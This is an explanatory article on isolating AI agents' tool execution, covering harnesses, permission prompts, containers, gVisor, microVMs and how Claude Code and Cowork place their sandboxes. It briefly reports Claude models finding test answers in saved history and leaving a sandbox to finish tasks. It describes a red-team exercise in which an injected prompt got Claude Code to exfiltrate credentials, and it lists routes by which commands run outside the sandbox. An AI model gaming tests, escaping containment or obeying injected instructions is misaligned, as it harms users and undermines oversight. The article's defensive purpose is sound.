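# Isolation standards and reference environments for AI agent tool execution

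## What it means to run an agent's tools in a sandbox

An AI agent is a language model connected to other software so that its output leads to actions. It can run commands, edit files or click through a program on a screen, then continue based on the result. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts the programmer Simon Willison's definition that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is an operation that the model may request, such as running a shell command or moving a mouse. Carrying out the request is called tool execution, and it has to happen on a real computer. A sandbox is an environment that limits what code running inside it can read, change or contact. Developers put agents in sandboxes because nobody has checked the model's commands beforehand, and because the model may have just read text written by strangers.

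### The path of one command

*Bash tool*, a documentation page from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, gives the example of a user who wants a list of the Python files in a folder. The application developer's program sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools. One of these is bash, a common shell, which is a program that runs typed commands. The model replies with a line of explanation and a block of structured text containing an identifier, the tool's name and the command `ls *.py`. The command has not run yet, and a field in the reply marks it as a tool request rather than a finished answer.

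The program around the model, known as the harness, takes the command out of the block, passes it to a bash process that it keeps open, and collects whatever the command prints, including error messages. Here the output is two file names, `analysis.py` and `process_data.py`. The harness puts them in a result block with the matching identifier, adds the block to the end of the conversation, and sends the conversation back to the model. The model then either answers the user or requests another command, and the cycle repeats until a reply contains no tool request. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* puts it, "the model never runs anything on its own". For this reason, *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model operating inside a harness, which determines what the model can access and how it may act.

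The model has no live connection to the shell. Anthropic's API doesn't store the shell session between requests, so the current folder, the variables and the files left by earlier commands exist only on the machine where the bash process runs. The harness starts and ends that process. If a command hangs, the harness has to kill it and everything it started, open a new session, and send the model an error message in place of the output. The model never receives anything the harness removes from the output, such as a password or the end of a long listing.

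The harness is ordinary software that controls whether and how a command requested by the model runs. It can refuse the command, show it to a person first, or send it to a different machine, and the text the model wrote is the same in each case.

### Whose computer it is

The model supplies only text, so with the tool described in Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the developer has to supply the computer. Claude can make 17 kinds of request, including taking a screenshot, clicking at a position and typing text. A click request contains little more than a pair of coordinates, measured in the pixels of the screenshots the model has received. The developer's application moves the pointer, captures the screen and returns the picture. It needs a virtual display, a desktop with some installed programs, and code that translates each request into an operation. Anthropic publishes a working example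 that runs all of these inside a Docker container.

OpenAI's *Code Interpreter* describes a hosted service that runs the model's Python code on a machine OpenAI provides. The developer turns the tool on in a request, can choose from 1 to 64 GB of memory, and can move files in and out. OpenAI discards the environment and its data after 20 minutes without use.

When Anthropic released computer use in October 2024, users had to provide the computer it ran on, whereas OpenAI's product ran in a sandbox that OpenAI hosted (Willison, 2024, *Initial explorations of Anthropic's new Computer Use capability*). Anthropic now runs a hosted sandbox as well, so who provides the computer depends on the tool rather than the company. According to Anthropic's *Code execution tool*, its sandbox has one processor, 5 GiB of memory and no internet access.

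A developer can offer Claude the hosted sandbox and their own bash tool in the same request, which gives the model two computers that share no files. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes uses the wrong one or acts as if they shared state, and recommends explaining the difference in the model's instructions. The model can make these mistakes because it has only its instructions and the returned text to tell it where code is running. The same request can also be run on a different computer. LiteLLM's *Swap OpenAI Code Interpreter for E2B/OpenSandbox* says that LiteLLM, a program that passes requests on to model providers, can intercept a call to OpenAI's interpreter and run the code in a sandbox the developer controls.

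Whoever supplies the computer that runs an agent's tools has the most to lose if they do damage. *How we contain Claude across products*, Anthropic's engineering article on its sandboxes, explains that code Claude writes in claude.ai, the chat service, runs on Anthropic's servers and never on the user's machine. Most of the work before launch therefore went into protecting Anthropic's infrastructure, and its customers from one another. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, instead runs on the user's machine, with access to their files, shell and network.

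### What lies beneath a command

The host is the machine and operating system on which a sandbox runs. It may be a laptop or a server in a data centre, and it usually holds things the agent should not access, such as other people's work or the owner's passwords.

The kernel is the core of an operating system and controls the hardware, memory, files and running programs, which are called processes. An ordinary program cannot fetch data from the disk by itself and has to make a request to the kernel, known as a system call. When `ls` lists a folder, it makes system calls to open the folder and read the names in it, and the kernel either returns the names or denies the request. Pirch and colleagues point out that on Unix-like systems almost every attempt to read stored data passes through a single system call. That makes the kernel a good place to enforce limits.

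A container is a group of processes whose view of the system the kernel restricts. For example, `ls` lists the container's files instead of the host's when it runs inside a container. Processes in the container still make system calls to the host's kernel, which all containers on that host share.

A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel. A command run inside it makes the same system calls as it would elsewhere, but the virtual machine's kernel handles them. A program called a hypervisor, with help from the processor, isolates the virtual machine from the host. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for general office work, runs code this way. According to Anthropic, Cowork's virtual machine has its own Linux kernel, file system and process list, and it can access the user's files only in folders that Cowork has connected to it.

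Product names do not always follow these distinctions. OpenAI calls its interpreter's environment a container but defines it as a "fully sandboxed virtual machine". Two services that both offer "containers" may therefore have quite different isolation boundaries.

An image is the stored file system and settings from which a container or virtual machine starts. It determines which programs are present when the agent runs its first command. In Anthropic's hosted sandbox, the image includes Python 3.11, a set of data analysis libraries and some command-line utilities. Without internet access, the agent cannot download anything else, so the image largely determines what the agent can do in the sandbox.

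### Three sources of harm

Anthropic sorts the security risks of agents by where the harm begins. One of its categories, user misuse, includes carelessness as well as malice. For example, a user might have an agent run a deletion command without understanding what it deletes, or skip a check because the user finds it annoying.

Model misbehaviour is a harmful action that nobody requested. Anthropic has seen a Claude model search a project's saved history for the answers to a coding test, and has seen Claude models leave a sandbox to finish a task. Although Anthropic reports better results on most of its behaviour tests as models improve, it does not conclude that the risk shrinks. More capable models make fewer plain mistakes but are better at finding a way around restrictions that nobody thought to write down, and the damage one failure could do grows with the access people give agents.

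External attackers reach the agent through its tools, its files or the network. In a prompt injection attack, for example, someone might write instructions into the README (the introductory text file) of a public software project, and an agent that reads the file to summarise the project may follow them. External attacks also include conventional attacks on the software that runs the agent.

In practice the groups overlap. During an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic persuaded an employee by email to start Claude Code with a prepared prompt. The prompt looked like routine setup work but told the agent to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Because the attack came through the user's own request, the model and its filters had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concluded that the only protection that works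 in such a case is to limit the environment, meaning which files the agent can open and where it can send data.

The main argument for isolation is that it works even if nobody has correctly identified who is at fault. If a password never enters the sandbox, it cannot leak from there, whether through a careless user, a model acting in an unexpected way or a thief. Defences that act on the model itself only make harm less likely, and an attacker who can keep trying has a better chance of success. Anthropic reports that, on a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and about 5 to 6% of the time after 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses.

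### Permission and isolation

A permission prompt decides whether an action runs. Isolation limits what the action can affect once it runs.

An agent might request a command that is meant to delete temporary files but would mistakenly delete other files too. With a permission prompt and no isolation, the user can refuse the command, but if they miss the mistake and approve it, the command can delete anything their account can delete. With isolation and no prompt, the command always runs, but it can delete only writable files inside the sandbox.

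Zhou and colleagues list sandboxing and human approval as separate parts of a harness, but their examples of sandboxing include Claude Code's permission modes, which range from full autonomy to a prompt before every tool call. These modes change how often a person can refuse a tool call, but they don't confine a command that the person has approved.

Claude Code originally relied only on user permission. It could read files freely but needed the user's approval to write a file, run a shell command or use the network. Anthropic's usage data showed that users approved roughly 93% of these prompts. The company attributes this to approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each prompt as they see more of them.

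That may well be right, but the 93% approval rate does not show it. Most of what a coding agent requests is presumably harmless, so a perfectly attentive user might approve nearly all of it. A better measure would be the share of harmful requests that users approve, which Anthropic does not publish alongside the approval rate. Its other data also give some reason for caution. Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users do, but they also interrupt the agent more often while it works, so a high approval rate can accompany a different style of supervision. The 93% does show a drawback of the prompts, since about thirteen in every fourteen interrupted someone for an action they then approved.

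Anthropic then added a sandbox that the operating system enforces. Commands inside it can write only to the project folder and have no network access by default. They mostly run without a prompt within those limits, but the agent needs the user's approval to go beyond them. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use.

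Both figures come from Anthropic's telemetry on its own product, published without sample sizes or a description of the tasks. Anthropic attributes the 93% to users in general and the 84% to internal use, so it would be unwise to combine them. The 84% measures a fall in prompts, not accidents, and some fall was almost certain because the sandbox lets most commands that stay inside it run without asking. People may plausibly read the remaining prompts more carefully, but neither figure measures that.

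Software can also grant permission. Claude Code's auto mode passes each request to a second model, which approves or blocks it. By Anthropic's count, it blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and lets through about 17% of the actions in which the agent oversteps its task. A simpler method is a list of allowed commands. Anthropic includes one in its sample code for the bash tool, but calls it "a tripwire for obvious mistakes" and treats a container or virtual machine around the whole session as the real control. The timing of any such check also matters. With computer use, Claude can request a click, some typing and another click in a single reply, which may be enough to complete a purchase or send a message. Anthropic therefore advises developers who want a person to confirm consequential actions to place the confirmation before each step.

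How useful a permission prompt is also depends on who reads it. A programmer can usually judge a shell command, but the office workers for whom Anthropic built Cowork often cannot, so Anthropic gave Cowork a boundary that is always on and does not depend on the user's judgement. The agent still has to change the user's files to be useful, so if it goes wrong, it can ruin the folder it was given to work in.

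## How processes, containers and virtual machines separate code from the host

Suppose an agent requests the command `cat notes.txt`, which prints a file. To open the file, `cat` makes a system call named `openat` with the file's path. The processor then stops running `cat` and starts running the kernel. Without a sandbox, the kernel finds the file, checks whether the user's account may read it, and gives `cat` a number that identifies the open file in later calls. Because the check depends on the account rather than the program, a command from the agent can also open the user's private keys.

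A sandbox either adds checks to this sequence or has other code handle the call. Following the same call through different sandboxes shows which code a user relies on in each, and what would have to fail before a hostile command could reach the rest of the host.

### A restricted process

The lightest sandboxes run the command as an ordinary process on the host but have the host's kernel refuse more of its system calls. On Linux, a process can use a kernel feature called Landlock to give up access to files for itself and for everything it later starts. A harness can use Landlock, without administrator rights, to start a shell that reads only system folders and the project. When `cat` calls `openat` to open `notes.txt` from that shell, the kernel checks the account's permissions as usual and then compares the file's location with the Landlock rules. If the rules don't cover the file, the call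 fails with a permission error.

Landlock restricts only some kinds of access. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) presents a process sandbox for developers' machines that uses Landlock to restrict file access, connections over TCP (the protocol behind most web traffic) and some communication between processes. Landlock has no rules for UDP and ICMP, two other network protocols. The sandbox needs Linux 6.12 or later for the Landlock rules it uses.

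Seccomp, a kernel filter for system calls, handles much of the rest. It receives each call's number and raw arguments, and can allow the call, refuse it or end the process. For `openat`, one argument is the memory address of the file path, and the filter cannot read the path stored there. It can therefore stop a process from opening files altogether, but it cannot allow `notes.txt` while blocking a private key. For this reason, Sandlock leaves file rules to Landlock and uses seccomp mainly to block calls for which Landlock has no equivalent.

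Whether to allow a system call sometimes depends on values that exist only when the call happens, such as the address a program wants to contact. In these cases, the kernel can pause the call and notify a supervisor, an ordinary process outside the sandbox. Sandlock's supervisor copies the address, checks the copy and makes the connection itself, so the program cannot change the address after the check.

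Bubblewrap, a small Linux launcher, gives a command its own view of the file system, containing only the folders that the user listed at launch. If the command tries to open a private key outside those folders, it fails because the file doesn't exist in that view. The corresponding tool on macOS is Seatbelt, which makes the kernel check a process's operations against a profile of rules. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) lists 21 other agent sandboxes and their mechanisms. Of these, nono uses Seatbelt and Landlock, and Fence uses Seatbelt and bubblewrap. The paper also classes the sandboxes built into Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and Grok Build as relying on the operating system or a language runtime rather than a virtual machine.

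With all these tools, the host's kernel still handles `openat` and enforces the rules, so a serious flaw in the kernel could defeat the sandbox. Wang and Zheng trust the host's kernel, the supervisor and the program that starts the sandbox, and they exclude kernel vulnerabilities from what Sandlock defends against. A careless rule, such as one that grants access to the whole home folder, can do as much harm without any flaw in the software.

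### What a container adds

In a container, `cat` also calls the host's kernel, but the kernel looks for `notes.txt` in the container's own file tree, which starts from the image. Four kernel mechanisms produce and limit the container's view of the system. Launchers such as bubblewrap also use some of them.

Namespaces give a group of processes a private version of a resource that the whole machine normally shares. A mount namespace holds the container's file tree. A process namespace holds its list of processes, so a command inside cannot list or stop programs on the host. A network namespace has its own addresses and ports, and a user namespace can map the container's administrator account to an ordinary account on the host. Namespaces limit what a process can see and name, but not how much memory it uses or which system calls it makes. Linux also doesn't have a namespace for every kind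 of information.

In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) used 28 probes to look for details of the host from inside five sandbox products on the same server. The container product, Daytona, revealed ten, including the processor model, total memory, kernel version and disk serial numbers. gVisor revealed two, one of the three microVM products revealed one, and the other two revealed none. Daytona's results aren't typical of containers, because the version they tested runs its containers in privileged mode, which turns off several protections. But any container would report the host's kernel version, since it runs on that kernel.

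Control groups limit the processor time, memory and other resources that a set of processes can use. If a faulty script keeps allocating memory, it reaches the container's limit before it uses up the host's memory. Control groups don't stop the script from reading files. Sandlock doesn't use control groups. Its supervisor counts the memory that programs request instead. Wang and Zheng consider this sufficient for programs that request too much by accident, but say control groups are stronger against programs that deliberately try to exhaust the kernel's memory.

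Linux also divides the administrator's powers into capabilities, such as the power to change network settings or load new code into the kernel. Container software normally removes most of them, so an administrator inside the container has far less power than one on the host. Ordinary actions need no capability, so an account with permission to read `notes.txt` can still do so with `cat` after every capability is removed.

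The fourth mechanism is also a seccomp filter, but with a general-purpose list. Andronchik and Lokhmakov checked Docker's default filter in May 2026 and found that it allows 361 system calls unconditionally. The default has to be broad because Docker's developers cannot know which programs people will run. Programs in the container can therefore still reach the kernel code behind all those calls, and the filter does not control what a permitted call does.

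The host is exposed if the shared kernel fails or if the container runtime, the program that sets the container up, has a flaw. Moore and Zenla (2025), in *Goldilocks Isolation*, examined seven vulnerabilities published between 2022 and 2024 that could let a program out of its container, including one in runc, the runtime that Docker uses. The host's exposure also depends on the container's settings. Andronchik and Lokhmakov looked for seven additional protections in Daytona, and operators could not add five of them without changing the product's source code, mostly because of its privileged mode.

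Linux containers need a Linux kernel, so on a Mac they run inside a Linux virtual machine supplied by a program such as Docker Desktop. They share the virtual machine's kernel, so a program that breaks out of its container still has to escape the virtual machine.

### A container on gVisor

gVisor keeps the container and puts a user-space kernel between it and the host. Its central component, the Sentry, is a program that implements much of Linux's behaviour for itself. When `cat` calls `openat`, gVisor diverts the call to the Sentry, which looks for `notes.txt` in the file system that it maintains for the container. If the file is on the host, a second component called the Gofer passes the request on, according to *Securing Operating Systems Through Fine-grained Kernel Access Limitation for IoT Systems* (2025).

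The Sentry is a process on the host and needs some system calls. Andronchik and Lokhmakov measured that a seccomp filter limits it to 84. To reach the host, hostile code would normally have to either take over the Sentry and then exploit a flaw reachable through those calls, or find a flaw in the Gofer. *Securing Operating Systems* rates this isolation below that of Kata Containers, which use virtual machines, because the host still handles some of the calls. Moore and Zenla make a similar objection and add that the file system remains shared.

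Administrator rights inside gVisor apply only to the Sentry's version of Linux. In *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, a demonstration by gVisor's developers, Perot and Chen (2026) give one container every capability so that Docker can run inside it. They explain that this grants no capabilities on the host. The same setting would be a serious risk in an ordinary container.

The weakness of this design is that a program may depend on some detail of Linux that the Sentry handles differently. Perot and Chen show that compatibility has improved. They ran three agents, a Chrome browser, a second browser made for agents, a chat server and a model server inside gVisor. Docker worked only with two extra network permissions, and a set of containers that normally find each other by name needed fixed addresses. The demonstration is good evidence that agents can run on gVisor, though it comes from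 gVisor's own developers and doesn't test how often other software fails.

### A microVM

In a microVM, the virtual machine's own kernel (the guest kernel) handles the `openat` call and finds `notes.txt` on a virtual disk. If the file's contents aren't already in the guest's memory, the guest kernel requests the relevant blocks from the disk. The request leaves the virtual machine and reaches the virtual machine monitor, a host process that imitates the hardware. The monitor reads the blocks from one large file that serves as the disk. The host's kernel carries out that read, but it never receives the path `notes.txt` or the original system call.

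Firecracker, which Amazon uses for its Lambda service, is a monitor of this kind. It emulates only a few devices, so a hostile guest has relatively little code to attack. Kata Containers is a container runtime that can work with different monitors. It starts each container, or each group of related containers, in a small virtual machine, which gives the workload its own kernel while letting people use existing container images and tools.

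When the file belongs to a folder shared with the host, the guest kernel instead passes the request to open it to a file-sharing service on the host, which opens the real file. Prasakis's SideKernel gives an agent access to the user's project this way.

Hostile code that takes over the guest kernel controls the virtual machine, but to control the host it must also defeat the monitor or KVM, the part of the Linux kernel that runs virtual machines with the processor's help. Moore and Zenla point out that KVM belongs to the host's kernel, so users of Firecracker and Kata still rely on that kernel being secure. They cite earlier research that found weaknesses in how both systems forward operations to the host kernel.

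Andronchik and Lokhmakov measured how much of the host's kernel each kind of sandbox uses. They ran a light workload (a trivial command) and a heavy one (a Python program that loads two data-analysis libraries) 100 times each. They counted how many different system calls the monitor, the Sentry or the container's first process made to the host.

| Software (product tested) | Kind | Different calls, light work | Different calls, heavy work | Calls its filter allows |
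|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Hypervisor (Arrakis) | microVM | 5 | 8 | Filter on 32 of 33 threads, size unknown |
| Firecracker (E2B) | microVM | 13 | 13 | 55 |
| libkrun (microsandbox) | microVM | 22 | 25 | No filter |
| gVisor | user-space kernel | 33 | 41 | 84 |
| runc (Daytona, privileged) | container | 57 | 62 | No filter |

The three microVMs are at the low end of the counts and the container is at the high end, which fits their designs. The counts don't measure how safe each product is, because a single flaw behind one call may be enough to break isolation, and Andronchik and Lokhmakov note that a small surface can still contain any number of bugs. The last column may be more useful to an operator. If an attacker took over the Firecracker process, the filter would still restrict it to 55 calls. The process that runs microsandbox's virtual machine has no such filter, so an operator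 would have to add one.

They also tested whether sandboxed code could reach 14 kernel features associated with past break-ins. It could reach 5 in gVisor, 7 in E2B, 11 in microsandbox and Daytona, and 12 in Arrakis. Despite the equal count, microsandbox exposes the host less than Daytona's privileged container does. In a microVM most of these features belong to the guest kernel, so an attack on one of them would usually compromise the guest first, while in Daytona they belong to the host.

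MicroVMs are common where many customers share servers. *Tide* (2026), a study of memory use in agent microVMs, calls them the sandbox of choice on agent platforms and gives Amazon's AgentCore and E2B as examples.

### A full virtual machine

In a full virtual machine, `openat` takes the same route as in a microVM, through a guest kernel, a virtual disk and the hypervisor. But a full virtual machine imitates more hardware. It may have a screen, a sound card, USB ports and the start-up software of a real computer, which lets it run an unmodified desktop system. Each extra device needs more code on the host's side of the boundary, and a flaw in any of that code could expose the host. A full virtual machine is therefore not automatically safer than a microVM, even though it resembles a separate computer more closely.

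Some hypervisors, such as VirtualBox, run as programs on an ordinary operating system, which users also have to trust. Others, such as Xen, run directly on the hardware. For agents, the main reason to choose a full virtual machine is to run software that a microVM cannot. Cua, a system for agents that operate a desktop, starts full macOS virtual machines, whereas SideKernel runs only Linux, so it cannot test a native Mac application.

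### WebAssembly

Isolation can also come from a language runtime. WebAssembly is a format for compiled programs that run inside such a runtime. A WebAssembly program cannot make system calls directly. To open `notes.txt`, it has to call a function provided by the runtime, which makes the system call to the host only if the access is allowed. This gives very fine control, and the Capsule sandbox uses WebAssembly for agents. However, the runtime only runs programs compiled to WebAssembly, which rules out most of what a coding agent normally uses, such as an ordinary shell, a compiler or a package containing machine code. The runtime is also a process on the host, so a flaw in it can expose whatever that process may access.

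### What the isolation costs

Sandboxes with more separate machinery take longer to start. Moore and Zenla timed complete container starts, from creating any virtual machine to running the container, on a server that already held the image. Docker took 0.57 seconds on average, gVisor 0.68, Kata 1.9 and Firecracker 2.4. Both researchers work for Edera, whose competing hypervisor took 1.1 seconds in one mode and 2.5 in another. Each average is from only five runs.

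*Tracekit Box* (2026) describes a system that gives each agent job its own Firecracker machine, and puts the boot time in the low hundreds of milliseconds. Moore and Zenla's Firecracker figure is higher, but both can be right because theirs includes the time to start the container inside the machine. *Aquifer* (2026), a study of how to start microVMs faster, explains that booting takes time because the host has to create virtual processors, network interfaces and disks for each machine, and cannot share them between machines as it shares parts of a process.

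A restricted process avoids nearly all of this. On a modest workstation, Wang and Zheng found that Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to a trivial command, for a total of about 6. In their test, Docker took roughly 44 times as long, or about a quarter of a second, which is less than half of Moore and Zenla's figure. Moore and Zenla's result for Docker also fell to 0.38 seconds when they started the same server with Edera's hypervisor. Absolute times evidently depend a lot on the setup, so comparisons within one experiment are more reliable than comparisons between papers.

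The delay matters more when the harness starts sandboxes often. If an agent ran 200 commands and each got a fresh Firecracker container at 2.4 seconds, the user would wait eight minutes. With one sandbox for the whole session, the wait would be 2.4 seconds. Operators can also start a pool of sandboxes in advance. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) describes Agent Sandbox, a project for the Kubernetes container-management system that offers such pools and can use gVisor or Kata. The paper gives no measurements. Starting from a saved state can cut a microVM's boot to milliseconds, according to *SpecBox* (2026), though connecting to the agent's tool servers still takes time.

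Once a program is running, isolation barely slows plain calculation. In Moore and Zenla's processor test, Docker, gVisor and Kata came within half a percent of one another. Firecracker reached only half their speed, but the researchers attribute this to their management software, which failed to use all four virtual processors, so the result is weak evidence about Firecracker itself.

gVisor falls behind on work that makes many system calls. In a test of 10,000 requests to a web server, Moore and Zenla recorded 15 milliseconds for Docker and 220 for gVisor. When they compiled the Linux kernel, which creates many short-lived processes, Edera was 5% slower than Docker but 59% faster than gVisor and 52% faster than Kata. Kata's poor result is more surprising, because Kata and Firecracker both did well in a test that only created new processes, which the guest kernel handles. Compilation also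 reads and writes thousands of files, and these operations may explain the slowdown if they have to cross to the host, although Moore and Zenla didn't test this.

*Caging the Agents* (2026) reports a milder effect from a healthcare deployment on gVisor, which added 2 to 5 milliseconds to opening a network connection and 20 to 40% more overhead to reading files in sequence. The paper considers both minor compared with the 500 to 3,000 milliseconds a model takes to reply. That is reasonable for agents that spend most of their time waiting for a model, but a coding agent that repeatedly compiles a large project would have a workload more like the kernel test.

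Sandlock's results show that a process sandbox can slow programs down too. The database Redis ran at the same speed inside it as outside, to within measurement error. But when the supervisor had to check each network message, a small request and its reply took 55 microseconds instead of 20. The delay would not be noticeable when an agent calls a model, but it might be in a program that exchanges many small messages.

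Memory use is harder to compare. A container needs memory only for its processes, because it uses the host's kernel, while a virtual machine also holds a guest kernel and usually has a fixed allotment. In Andronchik and Lokhmakov's tests, reported memory was about 0.5 GB for the E2B and microsandbox microVMs and about 19 GB for Arrakis. These figures are default allotments, so they don't show how much memory the isolation itself uses.

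Some agents also need a graphics card, usually to run a model locally. Perot and Chen ran their model server inside gVisor on a machine with eight NVIDIA cards, using an option that gives the sandbox access to the host's NVIDIA driver. A hostile program in the sandbox could then attack that driver. Operators can give a virtual machine a whole card if its monitor supports this, but a monitor that leaves out devices to stay small may not.

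### SideKernel and the cost of inconvenience

People may avoid sandboxes for reasons other than speed. Before building SideKernel, a microVM sandbox for coding agents on Macs, Prasakis surveyed 80 people, 68 of whom used coding agents. Twenty-six of those 68 (38.2%) used an isolation environment, 7 had stopped using one and 35 had never tried one. Of those who had never tried one, 21 had never considered it, 11 knew of no good option and 9 thought the benefit wasn't worth the effort.

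Of the 33 people who use or have used a sandbox, only 4 complained that it was slow. Eight had trouble with network connections, 8 disliked having to set up their tools again, and 7 found it hard to share files with the host.

Prasakis recruited people for the informal survey through his professional network, a start-up community and university forums, and a third of the agent users worked in security, so he expects the true rate of sandbox use to be lower than 38.2%. It is also unclear what respondents counted as a sandbox. Seven of the 35 people who said they had never used an isolation environment also said that the one built into their coding agent was enough. The 38.2% is therefore probably closer to the share of people who set up their own sandbox than to the share whose agents run under some restriction.

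SideKernel's design responds to these complaints. When the user types `sidekernel` in a folder, a monitor built on Apple's virtualization software starts a new microVM with a small Linux kernel from the Kata project and an Ubuntu file system, and connects the folder to it. A small program inside the microVM makes any network port the agent opens available on the Mac. The user can copy and paste between the two systems and save installed tools for later sessions. In return, Prasakis accepted some risk, since the agent can change or delete anything in the connected folder and can offer a malicious service to the host through an opened port.

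To evaluate it, he looked for sandboxes that run locally on a Mac, use a microVM and offer an interactive shell. He tested four besides his own and could not get a fifth to work. The 23 tests checked whether each product had a built-in way to do a task, such as pasting an image into the agent's session or keeping installed packages after a restart. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each passed 19, while microsandbox, Shuru and SmolVM each passed 12.

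SideKernel and Docker scored equally overall but had different strengths. SideKernel passed 8 of 9 file-sharing tests against Docker's 6, but Docker passed all 5 networking tests and SideKernel only 3. SideKernel can block internet access except to Claude's servers, but users can't allow other addresses. Prasakis wrote the tests from the same list of complaints that guided his design and ran them himself, which would favour SideKernel even with fixed pass criteria. He tested neither speed nor resistance to attack, and nobody has formally reviewed the code's security. The study shows that a local microVM can offer many of the conveniences users asked for, but not that people would adopt it or that SideKernel confines a hostile agent.

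In the comparison below, the start-up time for a restricted process comes from Wang and Zheng, the microVM boot time from *Tracekit Box* and the other times from Moore and Zenla.

| Arrangement | Kernel | Code exposed to a hostile command | Start-up time | Typical agent products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted process | Shared with the host | Host kernel, minus what the rules block; any supervisor | About 5 ms added | nono, Fence |
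| Container | Shared with the host | Host kernel, minus what the filter blocks; container runtime | 0.57 s | Yolobox, AIO Sandbox |
| Container on gVisor | User-space kernel in front of the host's | Sentry and Gofer first, then a limited part of the host kernel | 0.68 s | Agent Sandbox with gVisor |
| MicroVM | Separate | Small monitor; KVM or another hypervisor | Low hundreds of ms to boot; 1.9 to 2.4 s including a container | E2B, AgentCore, Docker Sandboxes, SideKernel |
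| Full virtual machine | Separate | Hypervisor and a larger set of imitated devices | No comparable measurement | Cua |

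## Which parts of the agent run inside the sandbox

A coding agent can act on a computer in several ways. Claude Code runs shell commands and has built-in tools to read and edit files or fetch web pages. It can also start MCP servers, programs that give an agent more tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. Users can define hooks, which are commands the harness runs automatically at set moments, such as after every edit. A vendor could confine only one of these and still call its product sandboxed, so the label means little unless we know which of them run inside the sandbox.

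### Six ways to isolate Claude Code

Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* compares six ways to isolate Claude Code. The built-in shell sandbox isolates only shell commands and the processes they start. The other five isolate the whole Claude Code process, along with its tools, hooks and local MCP servers.

| Component | Built-in shell sandbox | Sandbox runtime | Dev container or custom container | Virtual machine | Cloud session |
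|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell commands | Inside | Inside | Inside | Inside | Inside |
| File and web tools | On the host, under permission rules | Inside | Inside | Inside | Inside |
| Local MCP servers | On the host, with the user's full access | Inside | Inside | Inside | Inside |
| Hooks | On the host, with the user's full access | Inside | Inside | Inside | Inside |
| Harness | On the host | Inside | Inside | Inside | Inside |
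| Set-up effort, as Anthropic rates it | Minimal to low | Low | Medium to high | High | None |

The sandbox runtime, a separate package still in beta preview, applies the shell sandbox's mechanisms to an entire program. A dev container is a container that a code editor manages, with the user's project connected to it. A cloud session runs in a virtual machine that Anthropic operates. Remote MCP servers run on someone else's computer, so none of these options confines them.

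The shell sandbox does not cover Claude's Read tool, which runs in the harness on the host. If a user forbids sandboxed commands to read a file of passwords, `cat` fails on that file, but the Read tool can still open it. To block the Read tool, the user has to add a permission rule, which Anthropic also applies to sandboxed commands. The University of Vermont warns Claude Code users that a control on one of these access paths does not automatically cover the other.

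Anthropic leaves the file tools outside the sandbox because they do not start arbitrary code. The harness can check the path before a tool opens a file, whereas a shell command may do more than its name suggests. This argument is fair for reading files but weaker for writing them because, as NVIDIA points out, an agent that can write to certain start-up or settings files can get code to run later without using a shell.

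Some shell commands also run outside the shell sandbox. The sandbox is off by default, and even when it is turned on, Claude Code runs commands without it if a required component is missing. When a command fails in the sandbox, Claude may ask to rerun it outside. The user is normally prompted, but an earlier rule that allows the command also approves the rerun. Users can list commands that always run outside, and must do so for Docker, which does not work in the sandbox. If a listed command takes its instructions from a project file, Claude can edit that file and so influence what runs with the user's full access. One setting forbids reruns outside the sandbox, and another makes Claude Code exit if the sandbox cannot start. An organisation that relies on the sandbox needs both settings and should keep the list of exceptions short.

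Anthropic does not consider the shell sandbox enough for unattended work because it covers only commands. Anthropic tells users who turn off all permission prompts to run the whole process in a container, a virtual machine or the sandbox runtime. For auto mode, where a second model reviews each action, it recommends this isolation but does not require it.

Some independent evidence on placement comes from Pirch and colleagues, who tested four open-source personal assistants with access to their users' files and accounts. OpenClaw uses no sandbox by default. IronClaw runs a tool in a WebAssembly sandbox if the agent calls it directly, but not if the call goes through an MCP server. NemoClaw puts the whole agent in a container. Nanobot has an optional sandbox, which the researchers turned on. Five of the 16 attacks tested the sandboxes, for example by trying to change the agent's code or collect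 stored credentials. All five succeeded against OpenClaw, one each against IronClaw and NemoClaw, and none against Nanobot.

Overall, 11 of the 16 attacks still succeeded against NemoClaw, including all five on the separation between users, sessions and add-ons within one agent. A boundary around the whole agent protects the host but does not separate the parts inside from one another. The counts do not isolate the effect of placement, since the assistants differ in other ways and four attacks did not apply to IronClaw.

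### Why Cowork's agent loop left the virtual machine

Anthropic has changed where Claude Cowork runs the agent loop, which is the harness's request cycle. In the first version, the loop ran inside the virtual machine with the code Claude wrote. Anthropic saw an advantage in this design because no outside process had the authority to exempt a command from the sandbox. By contrast, a process outside the sandbox in Claude Code decides whether to sandbox each command, so a persuasive malicious instruction or a tired user's click can let a command run without the sandbox.

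When Cowork's agent loop ran inside the virtual machine, any failure during startup made all of Cowork unusable, including the part that might have helped the user fix the problem. Anthropic therefore moved the loop to the host and left code execution in the virtual machine. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, file and web tools now keep working if the virtual machine fails, while shell commands return a message that the workspace is unavailable.

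Anthropic also moved local MCP servers out of the virtual machine, but for different reasons. They were harder to audit there, and updates to the virtual machine could break the software they depended on. Servers that had to work with a program on the host, such as a database, could not run inside it. Anthropic now treats local servers like any other software a user installs, and administrators can disable them on managed devices.

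The virtual machine still controls which files and network addresses Claude's code can reach, so Anthropic says that moving the loop out of it had "minimal security impact". But the loop's own file operations and web fetches now run directly on the user's device, where the application's permission checks limit them. A mistake in those checks could now expose much more than when the loop ran in the virtual machine, where it could expose only what the machine could access.

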